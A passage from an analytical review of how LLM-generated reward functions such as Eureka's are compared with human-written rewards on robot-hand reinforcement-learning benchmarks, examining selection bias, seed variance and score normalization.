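Many later papers test on only some of the 29 tasks. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organizes the search for rewards as a tree and tests this method on 17 tasks, ten of the 20 two-handed tasks from Bi-DexHands and seven from Isaac Gym. *MLREF* also uses ten of the two-handed tasks.

An obvious reason to use fewer tasks is to save compute, since comparing several methods means running the searches for each one. Gao and colleagues describe their 17 tasks as diverse, covering locomotion and manipulation with arms and hands. But requiring diversity does not narrow the choice much, since there are 184,756 ways to pick ten tasks out of 20.

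The choice of tasks can change the result considerably. Suppose a new method beats Eureka by 20 percentage points on five of the 20 tasks and ties on the other 15. Its average advantage is five points over all 20 tasks, ten points over a subset of ten that includes all five, and zero over a subset that includes none of them. Researchers can skew the result this way without intending to mislead, for example by dropping tasks that Eureka already solves because those leave no room for improvement. Choosing the subset before running the new method is safer, and running all 20 tasks is safer still.

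A smaller selection also gives more weight to each flawed test. *R^2E* (2026) evaluates another system for generating rewards on a subset that includes Kettle, SwingCup, PushBlock and ReOrientation. If it uses Eureka's success tests, its average depends partly on tests that a policy can pass without pouring from the kettle or fully turning the cup.

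## How did Eureka's rewards compare with expert-written ones, and was the comparison even?

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's final rewards with three alternatives:

- Human: the shaped reward that came with each benchmark task.
- Sparse: the task score F itself, used as the reward.
- Language to Rewards: their own adaptation of the system by Yu and colleagues, in which a language model fills in a template and picks from ready-made reward terms.

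Eureka trained five policies with PPO for each final reward. The PPO settings differed between tasks but not between rewards. Eureka measured F at ten evenly spaced checkpoints in each run, kept the highest value, and averaged these values over the five runs. Keeping the highest value raises scores, but every method had the same number of checkpoints.

### Where the 83% comes from

Eureka's reward matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 of 29 tasks (83%) in total. The abstract gives the same percentage for tasks on which Eureka "outperforms human experts", so "outperforms" appears to include ties. Ma and colleagues do not say how close two scores must be to count as a tie.

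Some ties are unavoidable. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, F is the time the pole stays up, so no reward can beat one that keeps it up for the whole episode. Eureka's abstract also reports an average improvement of 52%, but this figure depends heavily on how the improvements are averaged.

Seven of the Isaac tasks do not use a fingered hand. Excluding them leaves 22 tasks, and Eureka was at or above human level on 17 of these (77%). The human reward did better on the other five, all of which involve two hands.

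### The template baseline

Language to Rewards kept up with Eureka on simple tasks such as pole balancing but fell far behind on tasks with many variables. Ma and colleagues helped it by modelling its ready-made terms on the human rewards, but their version also left the language model with less to decide. In the original, Yu and colleagues let the model set the weight and target value of each term. In the adaptation for two-handed tasks, the model mostly chooses which things to bring together, such as a palm and a handle. Every term has the same weight, so this version cannot reproduce the human reward for throwing an object between the hands, which weights distance 50 times as heavily as rotation.

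One of Eureka's rewards for Kettle, the task of pouring from a kettle into a bucket, consists of six equally weighted distances. Policies trained on it succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 11% for the human-written reward.

Eureka could try up to 400 candidates per task, while Language to Rewards had 80. The extra attempts do not explain the whole gap, because Eureka's first round alone, also 80 candidates over five searches, already produced better rewards. Being able to write any code probably helped Eureka, at least compared with a template as restrictive as the one in Language to Rewards.

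### One published reward against 400 candidates

Eureka used F to choose among up to 80 candidates in each of five searches, and Ma and colleagues then used F to judge the winner. They compared it with a single published human-written reward, which they did not revise. Its authors probably tried other versions before publishing it, but there seems to be no record of how many.

Those authors may also have wanted things that F does not measure. Zhang and colleagues, who used the human rewards as a baseline for their own search method, give the one for turning an object with an Allegro or Shadow Hand as

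−10 · (distance from target position) + 1 / (|rotation error| + 0.1) − 0.0002 · (sum of squared motor commands).

The last term discourages large motor commands, while F only counts how many target orientations the hand reaches. An engineer might want gentle control for its own sake, but Eureka's search favors such a term only if it also raises F.

A simple model shows how much the number of attempts can matter. Suppose a person and a language model are equally good at writing rewards, so that the quality of every draft is an independent draw from the same distribution. The best of n drafts by the model then beats the best of m drafts by the person with probability

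n / (n + m).

If a model and a person were equally good at writing rewards, the best of 400 drafts from the model would beat a single draft from the person 99.8% of the time. The person would need about 83 drafts to bring the model's share of wins down to Eureka's 24 out of 29. This calculation fits Eureka only roughly, because many of its candidates are revisions of earlier ones, some crash, and the 24 wins include ties. Still, a high share of wins after 400 attempts does not show that a typical generated reward is better than an expert's.

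The first-round results suggest that the comparison was not even. On both benchmarks, Eureka's average performance started below that of the human rewards and overtook it only after revision. That starting average already came from the best first-round candidates.

Restarting the search also helps, even if no single search is reliable. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system that writes rewards for a racing game rather than a manipulation task. Three of its ten runs produced an agent that beat GT Sophy, an established racing agent and a strong baseline. If that 30% rate holds, the best of five independent runs would beat GT Sophy 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A method that usually loses can therefore look reliable when only its best run counts. The match with Eureka's 83% is a coincidence.

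Someone who needs a working controller and has the computers to train 400 policies can reasonably search this way and use the best reward available. But the problem is using the result as evidence of who designs rewards better, because Eureka had many scored attempts at each task and the human reward was not revised further.

### PPO settings that favour the human rewards

The training settings worked against Eureka. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' own PPO settings, which people had tuned to make the human rewards work well. Booth and colleagues found in their small grid game that changing only the discount factor could almost completely reorder a ranking of rewards. If this is even partly true of robot-hand tasks, a good generated reward could lose because the settings do not suit it.

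Ma and colleagues saw a possible sign of this on the two-handed tasks, where the learning curves for Eureka's rewards rose faster on average than those for the human rewards but were less smooth. They suspected that the PPO settings were responsible, but they kept the settings fixed and did not test this by retuning PPO for Eureka's final rewards.

Eureka's search compensates for some of the disadvantage. Every candidate trains with the same PPO settings as the final reward, so candidates that don't suit those settings tend to score badly and drop out. First-round candidates benefited less from this selection, so some of their deficit against the human rewards may reflect the settings rather than the quality of the code. How much the settings lowered Eureka's final scores is unknown, and measuring it would take a second set of runs with PPO tuned separately for each reward.

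### How good were the human rewards?

The quality of the human rewards varies widely. Gao and colleagues retrained policies on the sparse and human rewards for seven Isaac tasks and reran Eureka with two newer models. They limited each method to 80 candidates, a fifth of the original number. The table shows the average task scores on five of the tasks.

| Task | Robot | Sparse | Human | Eureka with GPT-4o-mini | Eureka with GPT-4o |
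|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllegroHand | Four-fingered hand | 0.03 | 11.41 | 13.87 | 22.55 |
| ShadowHand | Five-fingered hand | 0.04 | 8.56 | 10.81 | 12.27 |
| FrankaCabinet | Arm without a fingered hand | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Ant | Four-legged robot | 0.14 | 6.75 | 4.87 | 5.77 |
| Humanoid | Two-legged robot | 3.01 | 5.89 | 3.29 | 5.44 |

The human-written reward is a strong baseline on the two hand tasks. Policies trained on it reach about nine or eleven targets in a row, while those trained on the sparse reward almost never reach one. Eureka beat the human reward on both tasks with either model, and nearly doubled its score on AllegroHand with GPT-4o. These results are good evidence for generated rewards on hands because they come from a different research group and required far fewer candidates.

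The results give less support to the claim about all nine Isaac tasks. Eureka fell short of the human reward on Ant and Humanoid with GPT-4o, and on four of the seven tasks with GPT-4o-mini. The smaller number of candidates and the change of language model may each explain some of this.

FrankaCabinet has a much weaker baseline. Policies trained on its human reward succeeded only 11% of the time, against 4% for the sparse reward, so a reward can beat the expert's there and still produce a policy that fails most of the time. The human reward still took some skill to write, since the graduate students in the experiment by Lee and colleagues typically did much worse.

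The human rewards for the two-handed tasks are just as uneven. Gao and colleagues divided ten of these tasks into two groups by how often policies trained on the human reward succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini and up to 512 candidates per task, Eureka reached less than half of the human reward's success rate on three tasks where the human reward worked well. It did well on the tasks where the human reward worked poorly. Some of this contrast is expected, because the second group was selected for low human scores, which are easier to beat. But a count of wins over the human reward still depends on how many weak human rewards a benchmark contains. Success rates are more informative because they show whether policies trained on the winning reward can solve the task.

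### What happens when Eureka starts from the human reward?

Ma and colleagues also started Eureka from the human rewards. They chose several two-handed tasks that varied in how well Eureka had done against the human reward, replaced the first round's output with the human reward, and had GPT-4 revise it as usual. On every task they tried, the resulting reward did better than both the human reward and the one Eureka had written from scratch.

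Having Eureka revise a human-written reward worked better than using either the human reward or Eureka alone. The human rewards therefore left room for improvement, but they also contributed something Eureka had not found in its original searches, even on tasks where it had already beaten them.

Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables a reward should contain but are less skilled at combining them. The Kettle task, where one revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91, fits this explanation well. The human reward and the revision use the same distances, but the human reward seems to combine them incorrectly.

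In the human reward, the term for bringing the spout to the bucket applies only when both hands are near their handles. For each hand, the distances from the five fingertips to the handle must add up to less than 0.7 metres. When both hands meet this condition, the reward gains

0.5 − 2d,

where d is the distance in metres from the spout to the bucket. If d is more than 0.25, this amount is negative, and the policy loses reward for having both hands in the right place. In the training run that Ma and colleagues print, the average for the left hand stayed above 0.7 at nine of the ten checkpoints, which is what this penalty would encourage.

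GPT-4's revision replaced the term with

5 · (1 − 2d),

which stays positive until d reaches half a metre. With the spout 0.4 metres from the bucket, meeting the condition costs 0.3 under the human reward and earns 1 under the revised one. The revision also made the penalties for fingertip distance much smaller, so the changed term may not account for the whole improvement. GPT-4 did not mention the negative values in its explanation. It wrote only that it wanted to give more reward when the kettle and bucket were close together.

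An engineer who looked at the same training run could have made this correction by changing one number. The benchmark's developers wanted a simple, uniform set of rewards and may have spent little time on each one. That explanation fits the results as well as the claim that people are bad at combining variables, so the experiment does not establish that claim.

### Are the generated rewards better designs?

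To check whether Eureka had merely rewritten the human rewards, Ma and colleagues took the transitions from training runs with Eureka rewards on the Isaac tasks, computed both rewards for each transition, and measured how well they correlated. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation tended to fall as tasks became harder. A few correlated negatively with the human rewards but still outperformed them. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover new design principles that may go against human intuition.

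One of their examples, for ShadowHand, had a correlation of −0.26 and a human-normalized score of 1.45, where the human reward scores 1. Its code looks more like a lucky error than a principle. The simulator stores each orientation as four numbers, called a quaternion, and reversing the sign of all four leaves the orientation unchanged. The reward multiplies the object's four numbers by the target's and adds up the results to get a value s. The object is exactly on target when s is either 1 or −1, and half a turn away when s is 0. The rotation term is

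exp(−0.5 · min(s, 1 − s)).

This term equals 1 when s is 1 and about 1.65 when s is −1, although the object's orientation is the same. It also equals 1 when s is 0, so an object facing the wrong way can get the same reward as one that is perfectly aligned. The term still rises towards the target over most of its range, and PPO evidently learned from it. A search that tries hundreds of programs and keeps the highest scorer can find a reward like this without insight into reward design.

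Two rewards can also correlate weakly and still favour the same behaviour, because potential-based shaping changes the reward at every step without changing the best policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of language-model methods on tasks without dexterous hands, uses a distance measure that removes the effect of such shaping, so that 0 means two rewards lead to the same best policies. On ten robot-arm tasks, Eureka's rewards were about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The distance did not shrink over five rounds of revision, and a smaller distance did not predict a better score. On those tasks, at least, the generated rewards mostly favoured the same behaviour as the human-written ones.

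The Eureka paper's best-known demonstration, in which a simulated Shadow Hand spins a pen through many cycles, includes no comparison with a human-written reward. Ma and colleagues present the spinning as something that manual reward engineering could not previously achieve. They first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained it further on the sequence of poses that makes up a spin. Policies trained with only one of these stages could not complete a single cycle. All the policies used a reward from Eureka, so the experiment shows only that two-stage training helps. The task is the ShadowHand task with a pen in place of the cube, so the human reward for ShadowHand would have been an obvious baseline. Without it, the claim about manual engineering remains untested.

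### What would an even test look like?

One option is to give an engineer the same task description, code, task score and number of training runs as Eureka, and let them revise the reward after seeing each result. Nobody is likely to write 400 rewards by hand for each of 29 tasks, but 16 or 32 training runs per task would be practical, and Eureka could work under the same limit.

A less demanding option is to tune the numbers in the human reward automatically. With three adjustable weights, trying every combination of seven values for each takes 343 training runs. If the tuned human reward matched Eureka's, Eureka's advantage would come from the search and not from the language model. This is plausible because in one printed revision of a human reward, for throwing an object between the hands, GPT-4 changed only two numbers.

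*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives another reason to run this test. Most generated rewards are weighted sums, and the study finds that later rounds mainly adjust the weights rather than the structure. Ordinary numerical search might adjust the weights just as well. With one exception, the study gives its methods nearly identical training budgets, but it doesn't compare them with an engineer or a tuned human reward.

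Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R*, built a system that changes the structure of a reward in one step and adjusts its parameters in another. They report that its rewards surpass human-designed ones on a range of robot tasks. A natural control would be to apply the same parameter adjustment to the human-designed rewards.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of the training budget. They searched over generated rewards on six Isaac tasks, including AllegroHand and ShadowHand, with 5, 10 or 15 times as many training iterations as the human reward received. Averaged over the tasks, their search beat the human reward only at 10 times or more, even though it uses training time more efficiently than Eureka's approach of training every candidate to the end. At the largest budget, it scored 56% higher than that approach. The human rewards stayed fixed at every budget, and the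 comparison leaves out whatever effort went into writing them.

Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, does not search over hundreds of candidates, so its results come closer to comparing one draft with another. But they do not cover multi-fingered hands.

Studies of people choosing or writing reward functions have not included a language model. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes an experiment in which 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for a version of the grid game that Booth and colleagues used. The experiment tested whether a numerical measure of how well a reward matches someone's preferences helped them choose. Participants in the earlier study by Booth and colleagues wrote their own rewards, but the study did not compare these with rewards from an automated system.

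For robot hands, the evidence supports only the claim that a search over dozens or hundreds of generated rewards often finds one that trains a better policy than the benchmark's published reward does. There has been no even test, but later papers often repeat the favourable comparison without its conditions. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, concludes that three systems like Eureka match or surpass human experts. The introduction to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes generated rewards as typically far better than human-written ones.

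## How much do the results vary from run to run, and what do the error bars omit?

Chance affects a Eureka score at five points.

| Source of variation | What Eureka does about it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes different rewards each time it gets the same prompt | Draws up to 80 candidates in a search run |
| Each candidate gets a single training run, which may be lucky or unlucky | Keeps the candidate with the highest score |
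| Some search runs turn out better than others | Keeps the best of five |
| The final reward produces a different policy with each PPO seed | Averages five new training runs |
| A policy's score rises and falls during training | Keeps the highest of ten checkpoints in each run |

Eureka averages results only over PPO seeds and keeps the best result at the other random steps. The error bars in Eureka and its successors also mostly show variation between seeds, so they omit much of what could change if someone repeated the work.

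### Does the variation come from the rewards or the seeds?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, use a standard identity to separate these two sources. Let J be the score of a trained policy and f the reward function that the language model happened to write. Then

Var[J] = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f]).

E[J | f] is the average score of reward f over all seeds. The first term measures how much these averages differ between rewards. The second measures how much a single reward's scores vary across seeds, averaged over rewards.

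To estimate the two terms, Wang and colleagues took five rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5 for each of four tasks and used PPO to train policies on each reward with the same five seeds. Two of the tasks are MiniGrid tasks, played on a small grid, and the other two use simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, but none involves a robot hand.

| Task | Variance between rewards | 95% interval | Variance within a reward |
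|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (find a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 96% | 66–100% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor (find a key along a corridor) | 50% | 0–90% | 50% |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 19% | 0–70% | 81% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% | 0–63% | 93% |

With only five rewards per task, most of the intervals are too wide to show whether the reward or the training seed causes more variation. DoorKey is the exception, because almost all the variation in success there comes from which reward the model writes. Success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points when Wang and colleagues trained one DoorKey reward on ten seeds, compared with 47.5 points when they trained ten different rewards on one seed.

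There seems to be no experiment of this kind for robot hands. A hand's continuous movements are more like the MuJoCo tasks than a grid game, which might suggest that seeds matter a lot. But a hand with 20 controllable joints is too different from Hopper for the percentages to carry over.

The split matters because extra seeds reduce only one of the two terms. If a researcher runs m independent searches and trains each final reward n times, the variance of the overall average is

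Var_f(E[J | f]) / m + E_f(Var[J | f]) / (m · n),

where f now stands for the final reward of a search. Suppose both sources have a standard deviation of 0.20 in success rate. One search with five training runs has a true standard error of about 0.22, but an error bar calculated from those five runs shows only 0.09. Even a thousand training runs would leave the true standard error at 0.20, because they would all use the same reward.

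Wang and colleagues got widely different success rates when they reran their method. On KeyCorridor, the full method averaged 87% success over ten runs, each with its own reward and seed. Four smaller reruns at the default settings, of three to five runs each, averaged 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%. The rerun that averaged 55% used five of the original ten seeds, but the model wrote new rewards for it.

### What do Eureka's confidence intervals cover?

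For the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from 100 training runs per method, five for each of the 20 final rewards. They also estimated the probability that a run with Eureka's reward beats a run with the human reward, and concluded that Eureka's improvement is statistically significant.

This supports the narrow claim that these 20 generated rewards train better policies on average than the 20 human rewards. Running Eureka's search again would produce different rewards, but the 100 runs include only one Eureka reward per task, so they can't be used to calculate what a new search would produce. This omission affects only Eureka's side of the comparison, because the human rewards are fixed, published code whose results vary mainly with the PPO seed.

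How much this matters depends on how much searches differ, which the intervals do not measure. Suppose the final rewards from different searches on one task have true success rates that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.20. The best of five would then be about 0.23 above the average search. If all five searches were repeated many times, the best result would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.13, enough to turn a narrow win on a single task into a loss. For an average over 20 tasks, the standard deviation would be only about 0.03. So the average advantage over the human rewards is probably more reliable than the count of 15 tasks out of 20, which depends on whether each task is a win or a loss.

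To explain why their reflection test uses averages, Ma and colleagues write in the appendix that the average over restarts is "more informative than the max", the measure used in their other experiments. The average is also the better guide for anyone who can run only one search, because the maximum is the best result from five.

Reporting the average for the two-handed tasks would have required little extra training, because the searches had already produced five final rewards per task. Training the four unused rewards on five seeds each would have added 400 training runs to the roughly 8,000 that the searches on those tasks allowed.

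### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a batch contains 16 equally good candidates. Each has a true success rate of 0.50, but a single training run measures it with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.20. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about

0.50 + 1.77 × 0.20 = 0.85.

Nothing about the winner is better than the other 15. With 80 such candidates, the top score would be close to 1.

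Retraining with the winning reward on fresh seeds removes this bias, because the new runs were not used to choose it. Its average falls back to 0.50. Ma and colleagues retrain with the final reward in this way, and Gao and colleagues use five seeds that did not appear in the search, so the final scores in both papers should be largely free of this bias.

To show search progress, Gao and colleagues plot the highest score found so far against the number of candidates, and interpret the rising curve as actual improvement in the rewards. But the curve would rise even if later candidates were no better on average than earlier ones, because the highest score tends to increase with the number of candidates tried. Comparing two methods after the same number of candidates is safer, provided their training runs are about equally noisy.

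Eureka's final scores may still contain some selection bias, even though they come from fresh seeds. Ma and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether they picked the best of the five searches before or after retraining. If they picked it first and then retrained its reward, the new runs are a fair test. If they retrained all five rewards and reported the one with the highest average, luck would still inflate the score, by about 0.10 if the five rewards were equally good and the noise was the same as before.

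Retraining the selected candidate also cannot recover a better one that the search rejected. Suppose the 16 candidates do differ, with true success rates that have a standard deviation of 0.10, while the noise stays at 0.20. The winner now scores about 0.89 in the search, but its true success rate averages 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the best candidate in the batch. Choosing on the basis of one training run therefore achieves less than half of the possible improvement over an average candidate.

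For bell-shaped scores, the fraction captured is

√(variance between rewards / total variance).

Based on the shares that Wang and colleagues estimated, this fraction is about 98% on DoorKey and 27% on Hopper. One training run per candidate is therefore more than enough on DoorKey but a poor test on Hopper, although both percentages are uncertain because the estimated shares are.

Selection also worked well in Wang and colleagues' DoorKey experiments. A single generated reward achieved 58% success on average, with most runs near either zero or 100%. When they generated three rewards, tested each in a short training run and fully trained the best one, the average rose to 92%. Perfect selection would average about 93% if 58% of rewards worked and the rest failed, because at least one of three would work with probability 1 − 0.42³.

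*MLREF* may show the opposite problem for hands. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of their system, the weakened versions often picked rewards that did well during the search but worse in the final test. They interpret this as overfitting, and selection on noisy scores would produce the same pattern. Training length could also explain it, because candidates trained for 3,000 epochs (rounds of data collection and updating) during the search and 20,000 in the final test, and the reward that gives the fastest early learning may not give the best results after longer training.

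### The best of ten checkpoints

Fresh seeds do not remove the bias from choosing checkpoints, because each new run brings a new maximum.

If a policy's score fluctuates around a constant level and the ten checkpoints are independent, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above that level. This upward bias grows with the size of the fluctuations, so it can differ between methods even when each has ten checkpoints. Suppose two rewards both produce an average success rate of 0.60 late in training, but the standard deviation of the fluctuations is 0.05 for one and 0.10 for the other. Their reported scores would be about 0.68 and 0.75, a gap of nearly eight percentage points, even though the rewards are equally good on average.

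Taking the maximum over checkpoints probably helps Eureka somewhat, since its learning curves on the two-handed tasks were less smooth than those of the human rewards. The size of the advantage is unknown. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to have similar scores, and early scores are often too low to be the maximum, so the real gain is smaller than 1.54 standard deviations.

The maximum score across checkpoints is a reasonable measure for someone who only wants one good policy. Chen and colleagues averaged each checkpoint's score over 2,048 simulated copies of the task, so a success rate of 0.60 has a sampling error of only about 0.01. A high score therefore mostly reflects a better policy at that checkpoint, which an engineer can save. But the maximum favours erratic training when it is used to judge the reward function. Reporting the last checkpoint's score, or the average of the last few,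 alongside the maximum would show how much the result depends on picking the right moment.

### What happens when the whole search is repeated?

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, repeated complete searches ten times per task. They compared Eureka with their own system, LEARN-Opt, which writes its own measures of success. None of the five tasks used a fingered hand; they were balancing a pole, hovering a quadcopter, making a four-legged robot run, making a humanoid run and opening a cabinet with a robot arm.

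Each search tested 40 candidate rewards in five rounds of eight, training a policy on each with the same seed. Cardenoso and Caarls then trained a policy on each of the ten final rewards five times, once with the search seed and once with each of four new seeds. They call the score on the search seed peak performance and the average over the new seeds generalization performance. Peak performance shows how good a policy the search found, while generalization performance shows how good the reward is.

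Averaged over the ten searches, both systems did worse than the simulator's original reward on all five tasks, by either measure. Cardenoso and Caarls summarize this as the average candidate failing. By "candidate" they mean the winner of a complete search, a reward already chosen over up to 39 others.

The best of the ten searches often looked much better. LEARN-Opt's best reward beat the original reward on the pole, four-legged robot and cabinet tasks when tested on new seeds. Eureka's best reward was slightly ahead of LEARN-Opt's on the quadcopter and humanoid tasks, although the intervals overlapped. On the cabinet task, Eureka's best reward failed almost completely. Some LEARN-Opt rewards for the quadcopter and cabinet tasks did far better on the search seed than on new ones, which is what selecting rewards on a single seed would produce.

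Even the results on new seeds are biased somewhat upward for the best search. Cardenoso and Caarls picked the reward with the highest average over the four new seeds and reported that same average. If all ten rewards were equally good, this would raise the reported score by about 0.77 times the standard deviation between seeds. Scoring the chosen reward on a further set of seeds would remove the bias.

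The error bars on the averages show the variation across the ten searches, which indicates what to expect from a new search. The error bars on the best rewards don't indicate this, because they show only the variation across four training runs of one reward.

The average result may be worse than a typical search with Eureka's original settings would produce. Cardenoso and Caarls used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, generated half as many candidates per search as Eureka, and trained policies with A2C, an older algorithm related to PPO. A few very poor searches could also have lowered the average, in which case most of the ten might still be acceptable.

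The results on the cube-turning tasks are more encouraging. When Gao and colleagues reran Eureka with two newer models, its rewards beat the human reward on both hands with both models. Three of these four leads are larger than three standard errors, where the standard error reflects only seed noise. The fourth, on AllegroHand with GPT-4o-mini, is only 1.6 standard errors. Two searches per task, each with a different model, are too few to measure how much results vary between searches, but the wins do not depend on a single lucky search.

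### Is MLREF's improvement larger than the noise?

On ten two-handed tasks, *MLREF* reports an average success rate of 0.708 for its own system and 0.664 for Eureka, and describes the difference as a 6.6% improvement over the best baseline. Readers can use the published standard deviations to check how this difference compares with the variation between random seeds.

Each task's score is an average over five seeds. If s is the standard deviation between seeds on a task, the variance of that task's score is s²/5. The standard error of the average over ten tasks is therefore

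(1/10) · √(sum of s²/5 over the ten tasks).

This gives standard errors of 0.020 for MLREF and 0.032 for Eureka. The standard error of the difference is √(0.020² + 0.032²), or about 0.038, and the observed difference of 0.044 is 1.2 times that. If the two sets of rewards were equally good, seed noise alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

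Three of the ten tasks account for 94% of the seed variance in Eureka's average, because some training runs on these tasks went much better than others. Adding seeds on these three tasks would make the comparison more precise than spreading the same number across all ten.

The check so far treats the rewards as fixed. The variation in the gap between the two systems from task to task also reflects how well each search happened to go. The ten gaps have a standard deviation of 0.23, so their average has a standard error of 0.072, and the average gap is only 0.6 standard errors from zero. MLREF scored higher than Eureka on just three of the ten tasks.

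The two systems also used similar training budgets differently. MLREF kept the best reward from three independent searches of 27 candidates each, while Eureka ran one search of 80. Restarting the search is a legitimate strategy, but this difference makes it harder to tell how much of any real improvement comes from MLREF's way of building rewards. Giving Eureka three shorter searches would be an easy control.

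MLREF's 0.044 advantage over Eureka may well be real, but five seeds and one final reward per task are not enough to establish it.

The same problem appears in reverse on ShadowHand, where MLREF scored 11.75 ± 9.69 and Eureka 17.11 ± 2.17. This gap is also only about 1.2 standard errors. A standard deviation nearly as large as the mean suggests that some seeds worked and others failed. For example, three runs that reached about 19 targets in a row and two that reached almost none would give roughly these numbers. If that is what happened, training with this reward produces either an excellent policy or a useless one, and the average of 11.75 describes neither. The five individual scores would show whether the runs split this way.

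A search that trains each candidate reward once can't reliably avoid choosing one that works on some seeds but not others. A reward that works on three seeds out of five has a 60% chance of looking excellent in its only test. If it does, the search will choose it over a slightly weaker reward that works on every seed.

### Why does Eureka's Ant score range from 4.87 to 12.35?

On Ant, the running task for a four-legged robot, Eureka scored 4.87 and 5.77 in the two reruns by Gao and colleagues. It scored 12.35 in *MLREF*, where it uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table lists both papers' results for five Isaac tasks, with the standard deviation over five seeds.

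| Task | GPT-4o-mini, default training length | GPT-4o, default training length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 20,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllegroHand | 13.87 ± 3.04 | 22.55 ± 0.99 | 25.48 ± 1.27 |
| ShadowHand | 10.81 ± 1.06 | 12.27 ± 0.91 | 17.11 ± 2.17 |
| Ant | 4.87 ± 1.34 | 5.77 ± 0.85 | 12.35 ± 1.29 |
| Humanoid | 3.29 ± 0.19 | 5.44 ± 0.88 | 7.95 ± 0.87 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.40 ± 0.20 |

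Variation between random seeds could explain the difference between 4.87 and 5.77, but the jump to 12.35 is too large for that. The newer model and the longer training are both possible causes.

Longer training probably raised the Ant scores more than the newer model did. In an ablation with long training, Liu and colleagues found that MLREF scored 10.77 with GPT-4o and 12.47 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a difference of 1.7 points. With GPT-4o and the default training length, Gao and colleagues measured 5.77 for Eureka and 7.10 for their own system. The score for Gao and colleagues' system rose to 12.34 when Liu and colleagues reran it with the newer model and longer training. Three search methods ended up between 12.3 and 12.5, which suggests that long training lets all of them approach the same limit. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have trained the same Eureka reward for both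 lengths.

On FrankaCabinet, the newer model with longer training scored lower than GPT-4o. The difference is within seed noise, and it could also come from a search that happened to find a weaker reward.

Training length also affects the comparison with human rewards. The human-normalized scores in *MLREF* use the human and sparse results from Gao and colleagues, who trained for the default length. On that scale, Eureka's Ant results are 0.72, 0.85 and 1.85. Eureka appears worse than the human reward in one paper and much better in the other, but both comparisons use the human reward's score from the shorter training. Training with the human reward for 20,000 epochs as well would show whether any of that lead comes from a better reward.

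## How does the way scores are averaged change which method wins?

The Isaac tasks measure success in different units, so papers usually convert each score to a common scale before averaging. In a raw average, ShadowHand, which counts targets, would far outweigh FrankaCabinet, where a robot arm opens a cabinet and the score is a success rate between 0 and 1. In *MLREF*, the conversion instead makes FrankaCabinet far outweigh the other six Isaac tasks, and it accounts for almost all of MLREF's reported 25% lead.

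### The human-normalized score

Ma and colleagues convert the score on each Isaac task to

(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where each word stands for the average task score of policies trained with that reward. The sparse reward gets 0. The human reward gets 1, provided that it beats the sparse reward; if it does worse, the absolute value in the denominator gives it −1. On ShadowHand, for example, the rerun of Eureka in *MLREF* reached 17.11 targets in a row. With 0.04 for the sparse reward and 8.56 for the human reward, its normalized score is 17.07 / 8.52, or 2.00.

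When two methods A and B are compared on the same task, the sparse score in the numerator cancels, and the difference between them is

(A − B) / |human − sparse|.

The smaller the gap between the human and sparse rewards, therefore, the more any difference between A and B counts in the average. But a small gap only means that the human reward was hardly better than the sparse one, which is no reason to give the task more weight.

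On FrankaCabinet, Gao and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.04 with the sparse reward and 0.11 with the human reward, so the denominator of the normalized score is only 0.07. One extra percentage point of success therefore adds 0.14 to the score, as much as reaching 1.2 more targets in a row on ShadowHand does.

### How Eureka's 52% was computed

Eureka's abstract reports a 52% average improvement over 29 tasks. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to the range from 0 to 3, because a few were far higher than the rest. The 52% presumably corresponds to an average of 1.52 for the limited scores.

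One of the rewards they print for FrankaCabinet has a normalized score of 11.98. A success rate cannot exceed 1, so the success rates of the human and sparse rewards in their runs differed by at most 1 / 11.98, or 0.083. Two research groups thus found almost no difference between them on this task.

If that reward was Eureka's final one for the cabinet, the limit took 8.98 points off the cabinet score and 0.31 off the 29-task average. Lifting the limit for this task alone would then raise the 52% to about 83%. (This is unrelated to the 83% of tasks on which Eureka equals or beats the human reward.) Limiting the scores was the more cautious choice, and the appendix discloses it, but the headline figure depends on where the limit is set. With the baselines measured by Gao and colleagues, a cabinet score of 3 corresponds to a success rate of 0.25, so a policy that opens the cabinet a quarter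 of the time counts as much as one that always opens it.

### One task and a 25% lead

*MLREF* compares its system of the same name with Eureka and RF-Agent, a tree search method, on seven Isaac tasks. It takes the human and sparse scores from Gao and colleagues and does not limit the normalized scores. Recomputing those scores from the two papers' tables gives the following.

| Task | Human − sparse | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
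|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllegroHand | 11.41 − 0.03 = 11.38 | 2.24 | 2.41 | 2.54 |
| ShadowHand | 8.56 − 0.04 = 8.52 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.37 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.11 − 0.04 = 0.07 | 5.10 | 9.44 | 13.67 |
| Ant | 6.75 − 0.14 = 6.61 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.87 |
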